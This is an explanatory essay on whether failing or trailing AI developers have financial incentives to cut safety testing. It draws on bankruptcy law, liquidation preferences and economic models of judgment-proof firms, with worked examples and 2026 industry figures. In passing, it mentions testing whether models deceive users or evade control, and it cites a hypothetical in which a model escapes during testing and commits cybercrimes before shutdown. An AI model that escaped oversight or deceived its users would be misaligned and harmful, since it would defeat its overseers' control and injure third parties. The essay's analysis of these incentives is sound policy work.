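# Would a failing or trailing AI company gamble on safety?

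## Background: how companies fail and who bears the loss

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and sells access to them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best known. Developers spend part of their time and money on safeguards, meaning the tests, delays, staff, security and usage limits that make an AI system less likely to do harm. Economists and lawyers have long asked whether a company in trouble skimps on precautions, since its owners would gain if nothing went wrong and would not pay for most of the damage if something did. Economists call such a bet gambling for resurrection. The phrase comes from research on banking and spread after the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when insolvent lenders put government-insured deposits into risky property loans in the hope of recovering.

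People who apply this idea to AI disagree about what it implies. Some think that being close to failure makes the gamble worthwhile for a company. Others think that fear of failure makes a company careful, because a company that fails loses its future profits. A third view is that competitive position matters more than money, and that a developer takes its worst risks when rivals are about to leave it behind, however much cash it has. Each view rests on assumptions about who loses what when a company fails, which is largely determined by company law.

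### Limited liability and the order of payment

Almost every company of any size has limited liability, which means its shareholders (founders, staff with shares and outside investors) can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts or damages. Someone who invests $5 million in a developer that ends up with $50 million of unpaid debts loses only the $5 million. The rest of the loss falls on the creditors, meaning everyone the company owes. These include lenders, suppliers of computing power, and anyone with a court judgment against the company for harm its product did. A lender chose to deal with the company and could charge interest for the risk, but a stranger injured by the product could do neither.

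The rule has exceptions. A bank can ask a founder for a personal guarantee, an injured person can sue a manager for that manager's own wrongdoing, and courts sometimes disregard a company's separate existence when its owners have abused it. These are all uncommon in companies with outside investors and orderly accounts.

When a bankrupt company cannot pay everyone, US law ranks the claims. Secured lenders come first, up to the value of the property the company pledged to them. The costs of the bankruptcy case come next, along with a few priority claims, such as some taxes and recent wages up to a cap. Unsecured creditors, including most suppliers and most people with court judgments against the company, then share what remains in proportion to their claims. Owners come last, and in principle they receive nothing until every creditor is paid in full.

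Suppose a developer goes bankrupt and its assets sell for $60 million. It owes $40 million to a bank, secured on its chips, $50 million to a cloud provider, and $30 million to the victims of an accident. Ignoring the costs of the bankruptcy case, the bank collects its full $40 million. That leaves $20 million for $80 million of claims, or 25 cents on the dollar, so the victims get $7.5 million. The owners get nothing, just as they would if the accident had been ten times as bad. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order, and even a rich developer might be judgment-proof if the disaster were large enough.

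### Insolvency and Chapter 11

A company is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth, or when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. A developer with valuable models but no cash may be insolvent only in the second sense. A company can also lose money without being insolvent. A start-up that has raised $1 billion by selling shares, has no debts and loses $300 million a year will stay solvent for about three years. Many young technology companies never default on a large debt. They close or find a buyer when their cash runs down and investors decline to provide more.

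In the United States, an insolvent company that hopes to save something usually turns to Chapter 11, the court process for reorganising or selling it. The company normally starts the case itself. Filing immediately halts most lawsuits and debt collection, and the existing managers generally stay in charge under the court's supervision. They may sell the business or negotiate a plan to pay creditors part of what they are owed, which the creditors vote on and the judge must approve. The company may also stop performing long-term contracts, and the other party's claim for its losses is then usually treated as unsecured, meaning it is not backed by collateral. If the rescue fails, the case can move to Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells whatever is left, which for an AI developer could include its models.

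### Who gets what in a sale

Most companies in difficulty look for a buyer before they file for bankruptcy. In a sale, the order in which the owners are paid also matters. Venture capital funds, which invest in young companies, usually insist on a liquidation preference, the right to get their investment back before founders and staff when someone buys the company.

Suppose investors put $100 million into a developer with no debts in return for 40% of the shares, and founders and staff hold the other 60%. If the company is sold, the investors' preference lets them choose between getting their $100 million back and taking their 40% share of the sale price.

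| Sale price | Investors receive | Founders and staff receive |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $90 million | nothing |
| $150 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| $250 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| $400 million | $160 million | $240 million |

If the company sells for $90 million, the investors recover most of their money, while the founders, who own the majority of the company, get nothing. For the founders, any price up to $100 million is the same as a collapse. Investors and founders can therefore disagree sharply about whether to accept a modest offer, even though both are owners with limited liability. In practice, a board often sets aside part of the price for key staff, or the buyer offers them well-paid jobs, because a sale is hard to complete if the people who built the product have no reason to help. Preferences normally disappear when a company lists on a stock exchange,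 because the investors' special shares convert into ordinary ones.

### Three kinds of trouble

A company that is running out of money has a deadline to raise more, sell itself or shut down. Founders and managers make the daily decisions, including those about safeguards. Investors decide whether to provide another round of funding, and they often hold board seats. Lenders have little say until the company misses a payment or breaks a condition of its loan, but they can then have a great deal. They also have different amounts at stake. A founder may have a career, a reputation and nearly all of a personal fortune tied to one company. A venture fund holds stakes in dozens of companies and expects many of them to fail. A lender can lose the whole loan but earns no more than the agreed interest if the company succeeds, so it has good reason to prefer an early, safe sale to a risky attempt at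 recovery.

When another company wants to buy the developer, the board negotiates and the shareholders vote, and investors with special shares can often block a deal. The founders risk losing control and, if the price is low, their payout, while the investors risk a poor return. Managers may care most about the jobs the buyer offers them. After the sale closes, the buyer decides which safeguards to keep. In some deals, the original company continues to exist. Google hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI and licensed its technology without buying the company. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) reported in October that the remaining company was filing for bankruptcy.

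Losing a race for good means a rival gains a lead in technology or customers that the laggard cannot close. This can happen to a company with ample cash and no debt. Lenders have little part in deciding whether to gamble on safety, because they expect to be repaid either way. The founders and top executives make that decision, and inside a large company such as Google or Meta, the heads of the parent do, for whom AI is one business among several. They stand to lose future profits and influence over a technology that many of them consider the most important of their time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in September 2026 that AI leaders saw a risk of falling behind if they slowed down and of losing control of what they build if they pressed ahead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that no developer had solved alignment (getting AI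 systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. Three days earlier, his company had released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap.

These kinds of trouble overlap. A developer that falls behind sells less and has a harder time raising money, and one that is short of cash cannot buy the computing power it needs to catch up. But a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, making owners pay for more of the damage changes little for an executive who fears irrelevance more than losing money.

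### What cutting safeguards means

Before releasing a model, a careful developer tests whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it deceives its users or evades their control. A shorter schedule means fewer tests and less time to act on bad results. A smaller safety team has the same effect more slowly. A company may also release a model before outside testers have finished, or spend less on protecting it from theft.

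A company can also cut back on safety by loosening its usage limits. Filters that block dangerous requests turn away some harmless ones too, which irritates paying customers, so relaxing the filters can raise revenue within days. The least reversible step is to publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that its behaviour depends on. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it. Publishing weights doesn't always mean cutting back on safety, since some developers do it as a deliberate strategy and test the model first.

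Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards the company requires at each level of capability. Outsiders can check the company's conduct against it, although the company can usually rewrite it. Faster testing does not necessarily mean weaker testing, because better tools can shorten the work.

Different safety cuts benefit a company in different ways. Dismissing safety staff saves money, but their salaries are small compared with the cost of computing power. Earlier release and looser limits bring in revenue sooner, which helps a company that is short of cash. A trailing company wants earlier release most.

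### The industry's finances in late 2026

AI sales grew very quickly in 2026, and the cost of computing power rose too. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it was buying computing power on short contracts at much higher prices than in its multi-year deals. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, a form of debt that holders can exchange for shares.

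Anthropic's spending commitments are far larger than its losses. It had committed about $895.4 billion, mostly to computing and infrastructure, and had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The immediate risk is smaller than the total suggests because the payments are spread over years. 정 (2026) reports in *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* that $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The amount due within twelve months is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Anthropic could have paid it twice over with the money and credit it had. The later payments depend on years of further growth. If that growth fails to come, the suppliers owed under those contracts will be among the largest creditors.

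OpenAI was in a weaker position. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50% more than in the second, but its adjusted operating loss widened to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its revenue is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). Including it gives a loss of around $13.5 billion, the figure reported in Kitson (2026), *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

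In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October, after some investors reduced their commitments, it was seeking about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). The round was still open on 2 December, when Kitson wrote that OpenAI had put off its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027 and that its lack of a credit rating made affordable loans hard to get. At the third-quarter rate, $20 billion would cover the adjusted loss for about five and a half months. This is a rough estimate because an operating loss is not the same as cash spent, and OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier in the year. These figures do not put the company near insolvency, but it needs a steady supply of new capital, and it is asking investors to believe that revenue will triple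 from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027.

The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology shares, peaked on 6 October 2026 and then fell. On 5 November, the hundred largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in market value, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres, and they already doubted the returns on AI spending. CoreWeave and Nebius, two of the companies known as neoclouds that rent out computing power, had lost half or more of their value in a month, and the price of insurance against a default by CoreWeave reached a record. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller firms to raise money.

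Despite the fall, Anthropic was still able to sell $81.3 billion of shares in November, the largest initial public offering ever, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Its shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price, while US indexes touched seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

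Private money was just as concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic alone took about 40% of the $510 billion that venture investors put into companies worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *2026，AI 重写风投*. In the third quarter, total venture funding fell by a quarter, and 27 companies with rounds of $1 billion or more took about a third of it, International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reported, citing Crunchbase data. One of the 27 was Safe Superintelligence, a developer founded in 2024, which raised $5 billion. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising profits. Conditions were harder for the American start-ups that build models with public weights to compete with Chinese ones. PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026) reported that they lacked interest from venture investors in August,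 two months before AI shares began to fall.

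## The case that a failing AI company gains by cutting safeguards

The owners of a healthy company have a valuable stake to protect. When the company is failing, that stake is already worth little, so a reckless release mostly risks other people's money and safety. Economists worked out both parts of this argument, one about lenders and the other about accident victims, decades before there was an AI industry.

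### A worked example

Suppose a developer owes $5 billion. If it finishes testing its next model and releases it with the usual safeguards, the company will be worth $4 billion. That doesn't cover the debt, so the lenders collect $4 billion and the owners get nothing.

The developer could instead skip the remaining tests and release the model now. There is a 20% chance that the model is a hit and the company is worth $15 billion. There is a 75% chance that it disappoints and the company is worth $1 billion. In the remaining 5% of cases, the model does $50 billion of harm and the company is worth nothing. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the following averages.

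| | Careful release | Early release |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | nothing | $2 billion |
| Lenders | $4 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Victims | nothing | −$2.5 billion |
| Total | $4 billion | $1.25 billion |

If the model is a hit, the company is worth $15 billion, and the owners keep $10 billion after its $5 billion debt is repaid. Early release gives them a 20% chance of this, worth $2 billion on average, and otherwise leaves them with nothing. The lenders have a 20% chance of being repaid in full and a 75% chance of getting $1 billion. The victims get no compensation, because the company has nothing left when they sue. Early release destroys $2.75 billion of value on average, but the owners still prefer it because a careful release would certainly leave them with nothing.

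### Shifting risk onto lenders

The lenders' side of the example comes from *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), one of the founding works of corporate finance. The paper compares the owner of an indebted company to someone playing poker with money borrowed at a fixed interest rate, who can lose only a very small stake of their own. Such a player should prefer wild bets to safe ones.

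In their model, an owner chooses between two investments that cost the same and pay the same on average, but one has a wider spread of outcomes. An owner without debt doesn't mind which to take. An owner who has already borrowed prefers the wider spread, because shares in an indebted company work like an option to buy the company from its lenders for the amount of the debt. The owner in effect buys the company if it turns out to be worth more than the debt, and walks away if it is worth less. A wider spread therefore increases the owner's gains in good outcomes, while the lenders bear the added losses in bad ones.

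Jensen and Meckling then made the risky investment worse on average, and showed that the owner might still choose it. Write V for the value of the whole company, B for the lenders' part and S for the owners' part, with 1 for the safe choice and 2 for the risky one. The owners' gain from taking the risk is

S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂)

The owners gain what the lenders lose (B₁ − B₂) minus the fall in the company's total value (V₁ − V₂), so they profit from the gamble whenever B₁ − B₂ > V₁ − V₂. In the example, the lenders lose $2.25 billion and the company's value falls by only $0.25 billion, from $4 billion to $3.75 billion, so the owners gain $2 billion. This calculation does not include the harm to victims.

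Lenders can anticipate this, as Jensen and Meckling themselves pointed out. A lender who expects the owner to switch to the risky investment will pay less for the company's bonds, so the owner bears the cost in advance. Lenders also put conditions in their contracts, such as limits on dividends and further borrowing. But a higher interest rate does not remove the temptation once the company has the money, and if a developer borrowed when it was healthy, its lenders may have set the rate expecting it to stay healthy. As for contract conditions, Jensen and Meckling thought that full protection would require rules covering most of a company's operations, which would almost make the lenders its managers. A lender that wanted to stop a developer from rushing a release would have to judge how much testing was enough.

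Two other economists, Eugene Fama and Merton Miller, had doubted that the conflict mattered much in practice, since an investment that raises a company's value by more than it costs usually helps both owners and lenders. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was an empirical question. Fama and Miller are probably right about a healthy developer, because a better model makes its shares more valuable and its loans safer. Their argument is much weaker when the company is worth less than it owes.

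Debt can also weaken safeguards without any gamble. Jensen and Meckling cite an argument by Stewart Myers that owners of an indebted company will turn down some worthwhile investments because only the lenders would benefit. Suppose the developer in the example could spend $200 million on security that would raise its value from $4 billion to $4.5 billion. If the owners had to put up the money, they would refuse, since the whole gain would go to the lenders.

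### Harm the company cannot pay for

The argument about victims comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), which analyzes how people act when they could not pay for an accident they might cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

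Let b be the benefit of an activity to the company, x the cost of its precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident given those precautions, ℓ the harm an accident would do, and y the company's assets. The activity is worth its full cost only if

b > x + p(x)ℓ

but a company that cares only about expected profit will go ahead whenever

b > x + p(x)y

When y is smaller than ℓ, some activities pass the second test and fail the first.

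The same gap affects how careful a company is once it has decided to go ahead. Suppose $100 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a $50 billion accident from 5% to 4%. The testing prevents $500 million of harm on average, so it is well worth buying. But a developer with $4 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so it saves only 1% of $4 billion, or $40 million, and skips the testing. Shavell showed that when the law makes injurers pay for any harm they cause, their care rises with their assets, and those with few enough assets take no care.

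His result is less bleak under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was careless. Reasonable precautions then remove the liability altogether instead of just making it less likely, so even a company that could not pay for the whole accident may find them worthwhile. Precautions also cost a poor company less than they appear to, because the money it saved by skipping them would go to victims if an accident happened. The economist Randolph Beard identified this effect, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that it shrinks as accidents become less likely. It therefore offers little protection against rare catastrophes.

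Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also asked which developers a $20 billion liability would bankrupt. He thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, but that start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. Much of what a start-up owns, such as its algorithms and brand, is hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and its staff can leave for a rival. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. By late 2026, Anthropic could cover a liability of that size, because it had about seven times that amount in cash and available credit.

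### Separating the effect of debt from the effect of limited liability

The indebted developer in the example has two reasons to gamble, because its owners escape both the losses that fall on its lenders and those that fall on its victims. Changing the numbers shows how much each reason contributes.

Suppose first that the developer has no debt. Its owners now keep the whole $4 billion from a careful release and expect $3.75 billion from an early one, so they choose the careful release, even though they still would not pay for any of the harm. But if the chance of a hit rises to 25% and the chance of a disappointing release falls to 70%, early release is worth $4.45 billion to them. They then release early, so limited liability can cause this gamble even without debt. The victims still expect to lose $2.5 billion, which brings the total value of early release down to $1.95 billion, less than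 half that of a careful release.

Suppose the developer has no debt but owns another $60 billion of assets, as a division of a large technology company might if the parent were fully liable. A court could make it pay for the whole disaster. Early release would then add $1.25 billion to its wealth on average and careful release $4 billion, so it chooses careful release. It makes the same choice at the better odds, where early release would add $1.95 billion.

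The same method shows how likely a hit must be before early release pays the owners, if the chance of disaster stays at 5%.

| Developer | Chance of a hit above which the gamble pays |
|---|---|
| Owes $5 billion | any chance at all |
| No debt | about 22% |
| No debt, $60 billion of other assets | about 40% |

At a 40% chance of success, the gamble is also worthwhile for everyone taken together. In this example, limited liability lowers the chance of success the company needs to justify the gamble from 40% to 22%, and debt lowers it to zero.

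Even a solvent, profitable company can gain from this gamble if it couldn't pay for the disaster. If the harm were $500 billion instead of $50 billion, the developer with $60 billion of other assets could lose no more than those assets and the value of its AI business. With a 45% chance of a hit, a 50% chance of a disappointing release and a 5% chance of disaster, its owners would expect to gain $4.25 billion from early release, slightly more than from caution, while the expected harm to victims would be $25 billion. Trout (2024) suggests in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that raising a developer's maximum liability far above about $200 billion probably wouldn't make it more careful, though the developer might do less of the risky work.

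### What plays the part of debt at an AI company

The incentive to gamble arises whenever someone else collects a large sum before the people in charge get anything, even if the company has no bank loan. Many AI developers have raised most of their money by selling shares, which makes them look similar to the debt-free company in the example, but they also have several obligations and deadlines that can create this incentive.

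The largest commitments are computing contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and would owe much of it however little its customers used. Many of those customers could cut their spending or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 its customers were under contract for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. To meet its commitments, the company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts its total commitments at about $900 billion, some running to 2045.

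Unlike loan payments, payments under these contracts buy computing power, which may be worth more than it costs while demand is strong. If demand collapses, the company still has to pay for chips it cannot use, and the contracts become a burden much like debt. A developer could therefore look almost debt-free in good times and deeply indebted soon after its sales fall. Customers might make sales fall faster. Jensen and Meckling observed that buyers of computers depend on the manufacturer for maintenance and new software, so a manufacturer close to bankruptcy loses sales. Businesses that build their products on one developer's models have a similar reason to leave early.

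Suppliers also lend to developers directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which the chip company Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for its equipment. The notes are ordinary debt in most respects. They carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a contractual "Breach Period". Each quarter, Anthropic adds the interest to the amount it owes instead of paying it in cash, so at 9% an unpaid note would double in about eight years.

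Convertible notes are a milder case, because holders can swap them for shares and so share the gains if a gamble succeeds. Existing owners therefore gain less from a gamble than they would with ordinary debt, and noteholders have less reason to object to one. Some of Anthropic's suppliers have similarly mixed interests, because they both sell it computing power and own its shares. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. A developer about to miss such a target would have an extra reason to release a model early, because it would lose new capital as well as sales.

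Liquidation preferences can put the founders of a venture-funded start-up in the position of an indebted company's owners. Talley and Sanga (2018), in *Fiduciary Obligations in Presence of Multiple Classes of Stock*, give the example of a company that could be sold today for $100, all of which would go to the investor. If the company carries on, the investor and the founder each have an even chance of receiving $150 or nothing. The investor therefore prefers the sale, while the founder prefers to carry on. Talley and Sanga compare this conflict to older disputes between shareholders and creditors.

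In that example the founder's choice is also better for the two of them together, since carrying on is worth $150 on average and the sale only $100. But because the founder gains nothing from the sale, he or she would still carry on if the chance of success were 10% and carrying on were worth only $30 on average. American courts have given founders some room to act on this preference. In 1997 a Delaware court let the board of Genta, a struggling drug company, borrow money to stay in business although investors with a liquidation preference wanted to stop the deal. Boards that investors control are more likely to take the safe sale.

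Finally, a cash deadline can have the same effect as debt. Imagine a start-up that owes nothing but has five months of money left and a model that needs six more months of testing. If investors won't fund another round without seeing a product, the start-up would run out of money before finishing the tests, so its owners have nothing to lose financially by releasing early. They would have something to lose if another company were willing to buy the start-up as it stands for $4 billion and the founders would get a fair share.

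### When the gamble is rational

Even when rushing a release costs the owners nothing, they gain from it only if it gives them a better chance of rescue than caution does. In the worked example, a careful release was certain to leave the company worth $4 billion. Real companies' prospects are uncertain, and a developer that looks insolvent may recover by selling a well-tested model. If a careful release had the same 20% chance as a rushed one of making the company worth $15 billion, the owners would gain nothing by rushing.

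The gain from cutting safeguards also has to be large enough to lift the company's value above its debts. Suppose loosening its usage limits would bring the developer an extra $300 million. The company would then be worth $4.3 billion and still owe $5 billion, so the owners would get nothing. A deeply insolvent company has little to gain from small savings, such as laying off part of its safety team, unless they give it more time. The theory mainly predicts large bets, such as rushing out a flagship model that might win over customers and investors at once. Small cuts make more sense for a company that is nearly solvent. If the developer were worth $4.9 billion, the same $300 million would leave its owners with $200 million after debts.

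Whether a company gambles also depends on who decides and what they would gain. Jensen and Meckling noted in a footnote that managers who expect to lose their jobs in a bankruptcy may avoid risks that the owners want them to take. They thought this most likely when managers earn more than they could elsewhere, have skills useful mainly to that company, or would struggle to find new work. Well-known AI executives and researchers often have other offers, which weakens this restraint. And if caution would lead to bankruptcy anyway, managers who want to keep their jobs have the same reason to gamble as the owners. A company with a real chance of surviving has less reason to gamble, because it also has future profits to protect.

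Founders who hold ordinary shares that rank below a large liquidation preference have the clearest financial motive to gamble. They may also have the power to do so, since *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) found that venture investors were increasingly leaving founders in control. But a founder might refuse because the gamble could hurt people, or because they fear being remembered for a disaster. The inequalities include only money, so they cannot show whether a particular person would take a gamble that is financially worthwhile.

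Anthropic has tried to separate control from financial gain. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company, so a successful gamble would not make them richer. A company that the founders set up has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders who wanted a riskier strategy could not outvote it. However, the trustees do not run the company day to day. The founders do, and because they own shares, they would gain from a rescue like any other shareholder.

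## The case that the prospect of failure makes a company more careful

In the previous example, the owners benefited from rushing a release because caution would have left them with nothing. Many struggling companies have more to lose. A developer that is short of cash this year may still expect large profits in five years, and its owners lose those profits if an accident destroys the company first. A company's survival motive is its wish to keep its future profits.

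At a leading AI developer, future profits make up most of what the owners have to lose. OpenAI was making heavy losses in October 2026 when it sought money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so investors were paying almost entirely for profits it had yet to earn. Failure is also costly in itself. Gilpatric and Butler argue in *Debt Matters* that restructuring an indebted company has real costs, and that companies try to avoid them even when they are far from default. In their model, however, these costs can make a company either avoid risk or seek it.

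### Two ways to fail

Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric added the survival motive to the theory of judgment-proof companies in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017). The basic theory assumes a company can lose only its current assets. In their model, as Trout summarises it, the owners of an insolvent company lose its future profits too, whether it closes or its creditors take it over.

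The company can become insolvent because of weak revenue or high costs, which is profit-driven failure, or because of damages for harm, which is liability-driven failure. Spending an extra dollar on care lowers the chance of liability-driven failure by making an accident less likely or, in a second version of the model, less severe. It also raises the chance of profit-driven failure, because the company has a dollar less to get through a bad year.

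A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Let y be the company's present assets, V the value of its future profits and c the cost of a precaution. The precaution lowers the chance of a ruinous accident by r and raises the chance of running out of money by s. Ignoring the small chance that both happen, it pays the owners if

r(y + V) > c + sV

The left side is what the owners save, on average, by avoiding the accident, and the right side is the price of the precaution plus the future profits it puts at risk. If the company runs out of money, the owners lose only V, because by then it has no assets left for them.

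In the previous section, a developer with $4 billion in assets skipped $100 million of testing that would have cut the chance of a $50 billion accident from 5% to 4%, because the testing would have saved its owners only $40 million. Now suppose the owners also expect future profits worth $20 billion today. The testing would then save them 1% of $24 billion, or $240 million, which is more than its $100 million cost. But it may also make the company more likely to run out of money.

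| Rise in the chance of running out of money | Future profits put at risk | Owners' net gain from testing |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | $140 million |
| 0.5 percentage points | $100 million | $40 million |
| 1 percentage point | $200 million | −$60 million |
| 2 percentage points | $400 million | −$260 million |

The developer buys the testing if the rise is below 0.7 percentage points. At 1 point, the two effects on its future profits cancel out, and the owners lose $60 million by testing, just as they would if they had no future profits to protect. Above 1 point, protecting future profits becomes a reason not to test. At 2 points, the owners would refuse the testing even if someone else paid for it and the only drawback was a later release. This matches Evans and Gilpatric's finding that when profit-driven failure is the main threat, a company takes even less care than the judgment-proof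 theory predicts.

When liability is the main threat, they found that a company can take more than the efficient level of care, which is the care it would take if it had to pay for all the harm it caused and could afford to. Suppose the accident would do $5 billion of harm instead of $50 billion. The testing would then prevent only $50 million of harm on average, so a company that could pay the damages would not spend $100 million on it. The developer with $4 billion would still pay for the testing, if doing so did not strain its finances, because a $5 billion judgment would bankrupt it and cost its owners $24 billion. This assumes that it could not raise the missing $1 billion, though investors who believed in its future profits would have good reason to provide the money.

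For the $50 billion accident, the same developer would pay at most $240 million for testing that prevents $500 million of harm. Excessive care is therefore most likely when the harm only slightly exceeds what the company can pay. When the potential harm is much larger, the survival motive still makes the owners more careful, but they take less care than the harm justifies.

Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind and treated care purely as a cost, two assumptions that fit AI developers imperfectly. Trout points out that making a product safer for its buyers can also make it better, and so more profitable. A coding model that is less likely to delete a customer's files should sell better, so testing for that fault may reduce both the risk of harm and the risk of business failure. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon does much less for sales.

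They also assumed that a company's profits cluster around a single likely level, though they recognised that a company launching a major new product might do either very well or very badly. A developer that depends on one flagship model is in that position. If success would make it financially secure and failure would bankrupt it, spending another $100 million on testing may barely change its chance of running out of money, while a delay that lets a rival take its customers could raise that chance a great deal. Trout notes that in such cases a company's care often does not rise steadily with its assets.

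### When victims would have had the money anyway

A company may have a reason to take care even if it expects no future profits because, as mentioned in the previous section, accident victims in effect bear part of the cost of its precautions. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that this effect can even lead a company at risk of bankruptcy to take too much care.

Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, express this in simple algebra. A company with assets A that spends x on care has only A − x left to lose in an accident. If p(x) is the chance of an accident, the company chooses x to minimise

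x + p(x)(A − x)

At the best choice,

−p′(x)(A − x) = 1 − p(x)

Here −p′(x) is how much the last dollar of care lowers the chance of an accident. The left side is what that dollar saves the owners in expected damages, and the right side is what it costs them. It costs them less than a dollar because, with probability p(x), an accident happens and the victims would have taken the dollar anyway.

Suppose a developer with $4 billion in assets has an even chance of causing a $4.5 billion accident, and $100 million of testing would lower that chance to 48%. The testing would prevent only $90 million of harm on average, less than it costs, but the owners would still gain an average of $28 million by paying for it. Without testing, they expect to lose $2 billion. If they test, they spend $100 million and have a 48% chance of losing the remaining $3.9 billion, for an expected loss of $1.972 billion.

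Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, replies that the effect matters less the lower the probability of harm. Few activities have an even chance of disaster. In the earlier example of the $50 billion accident, the effect saves the owners only $4 million. They would still lose $56 million by testing, so they would skip it. Trout adds that the effect applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely, not those that limit the damage. Miceli and Segerson found that under a negligence rule, no company takes more care than the law requires. A company too poor to find the legal standard worth meeting takes less, even though precautions are still cheaper for it than they appear.

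Shavell also mentions that a company has more to lose, and so more reason to take care, if victims can claim what it earned from the activity as well as the assets it started with. A developer that has earned and kept several billion dollars from a model before the model causes harm has a stronger reason to take care than it would from its starting assets alone.

Beard's effect makes a company more careful when it fears bankruptcy from an accident, but does little when it fears bankruptcy from poor sales. Suppose poor sales give a developer a 60% chance of running out of money whether or not it tests. A dollar of testing costs its owners only 40 cents on average, because if the company fails, the dollar would have gone to creditors anyway. But avoiding an accident is also worth only 40% as much to the owners, since it does them no good if the company fails, so the two reductions cancel out.

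### Customers, lenders and managers

Customers can punish a careless company long before a court does. Many of Anthropic's business customers, for example, could move to another developer within weeks of a serious incident. Trout's review of the economic literature finds that reputation often makes up for what buyers cannot see, and that companies selling similar products may even compete on safety. But reputation works less well as competition increases, and companies take less care over dangers that buyers cannot observe. Customers also have less reason to leave when the victims are strangers. In Trout's example, a model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. No customer has bought a faulty product, although some might worry about what the company will do next.

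Lenders can insist on precautions, and evidence from pollution suggests they do when they share the cost of the damage. A federal appeals court ruled in the Apex Oil case that a company could not use Chapter 11 bankruptcy to escape certain clean-up obligations. *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) found that affected companies then paid more to borrow, did more to prevent pollution and released less of the pollutants concerned. Conversely, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) found that borrowers committed 17.54% more environmental violations after a US law made secured lenders less responsible for cleaning up property pledged to them. The effects were stronger at companies close to bankruptcy.

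A cloud provider with an unsecured claim on an AI developer has more reason to ask about safeguards than a bank that can sell the chips the developer pledged as collateral. A company that buys a developer outright usually takes on its lawsuits, and will pay less if it finds poor records or unexplained incidents. Founders who hope to sell therefore have a reason to keep the company in good order, at least in the areas a buyer can check.

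Managers have their own reasons to keep a company from collapsing, but they can do that without making the public safer. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, examined companies that faced a new risk of lawsuits after substances their workers had handled were identified as carcinogens. These companies, especially the financially weak ones, tended to buy large, unrelated businesses with strong cash flow. The purchases probably made bankruptcy less likely, and the managers may have made them partly to protect themselves. This is evidence against the idea that weak companies always gamble, but buying another business does not make the original one less dangerous.

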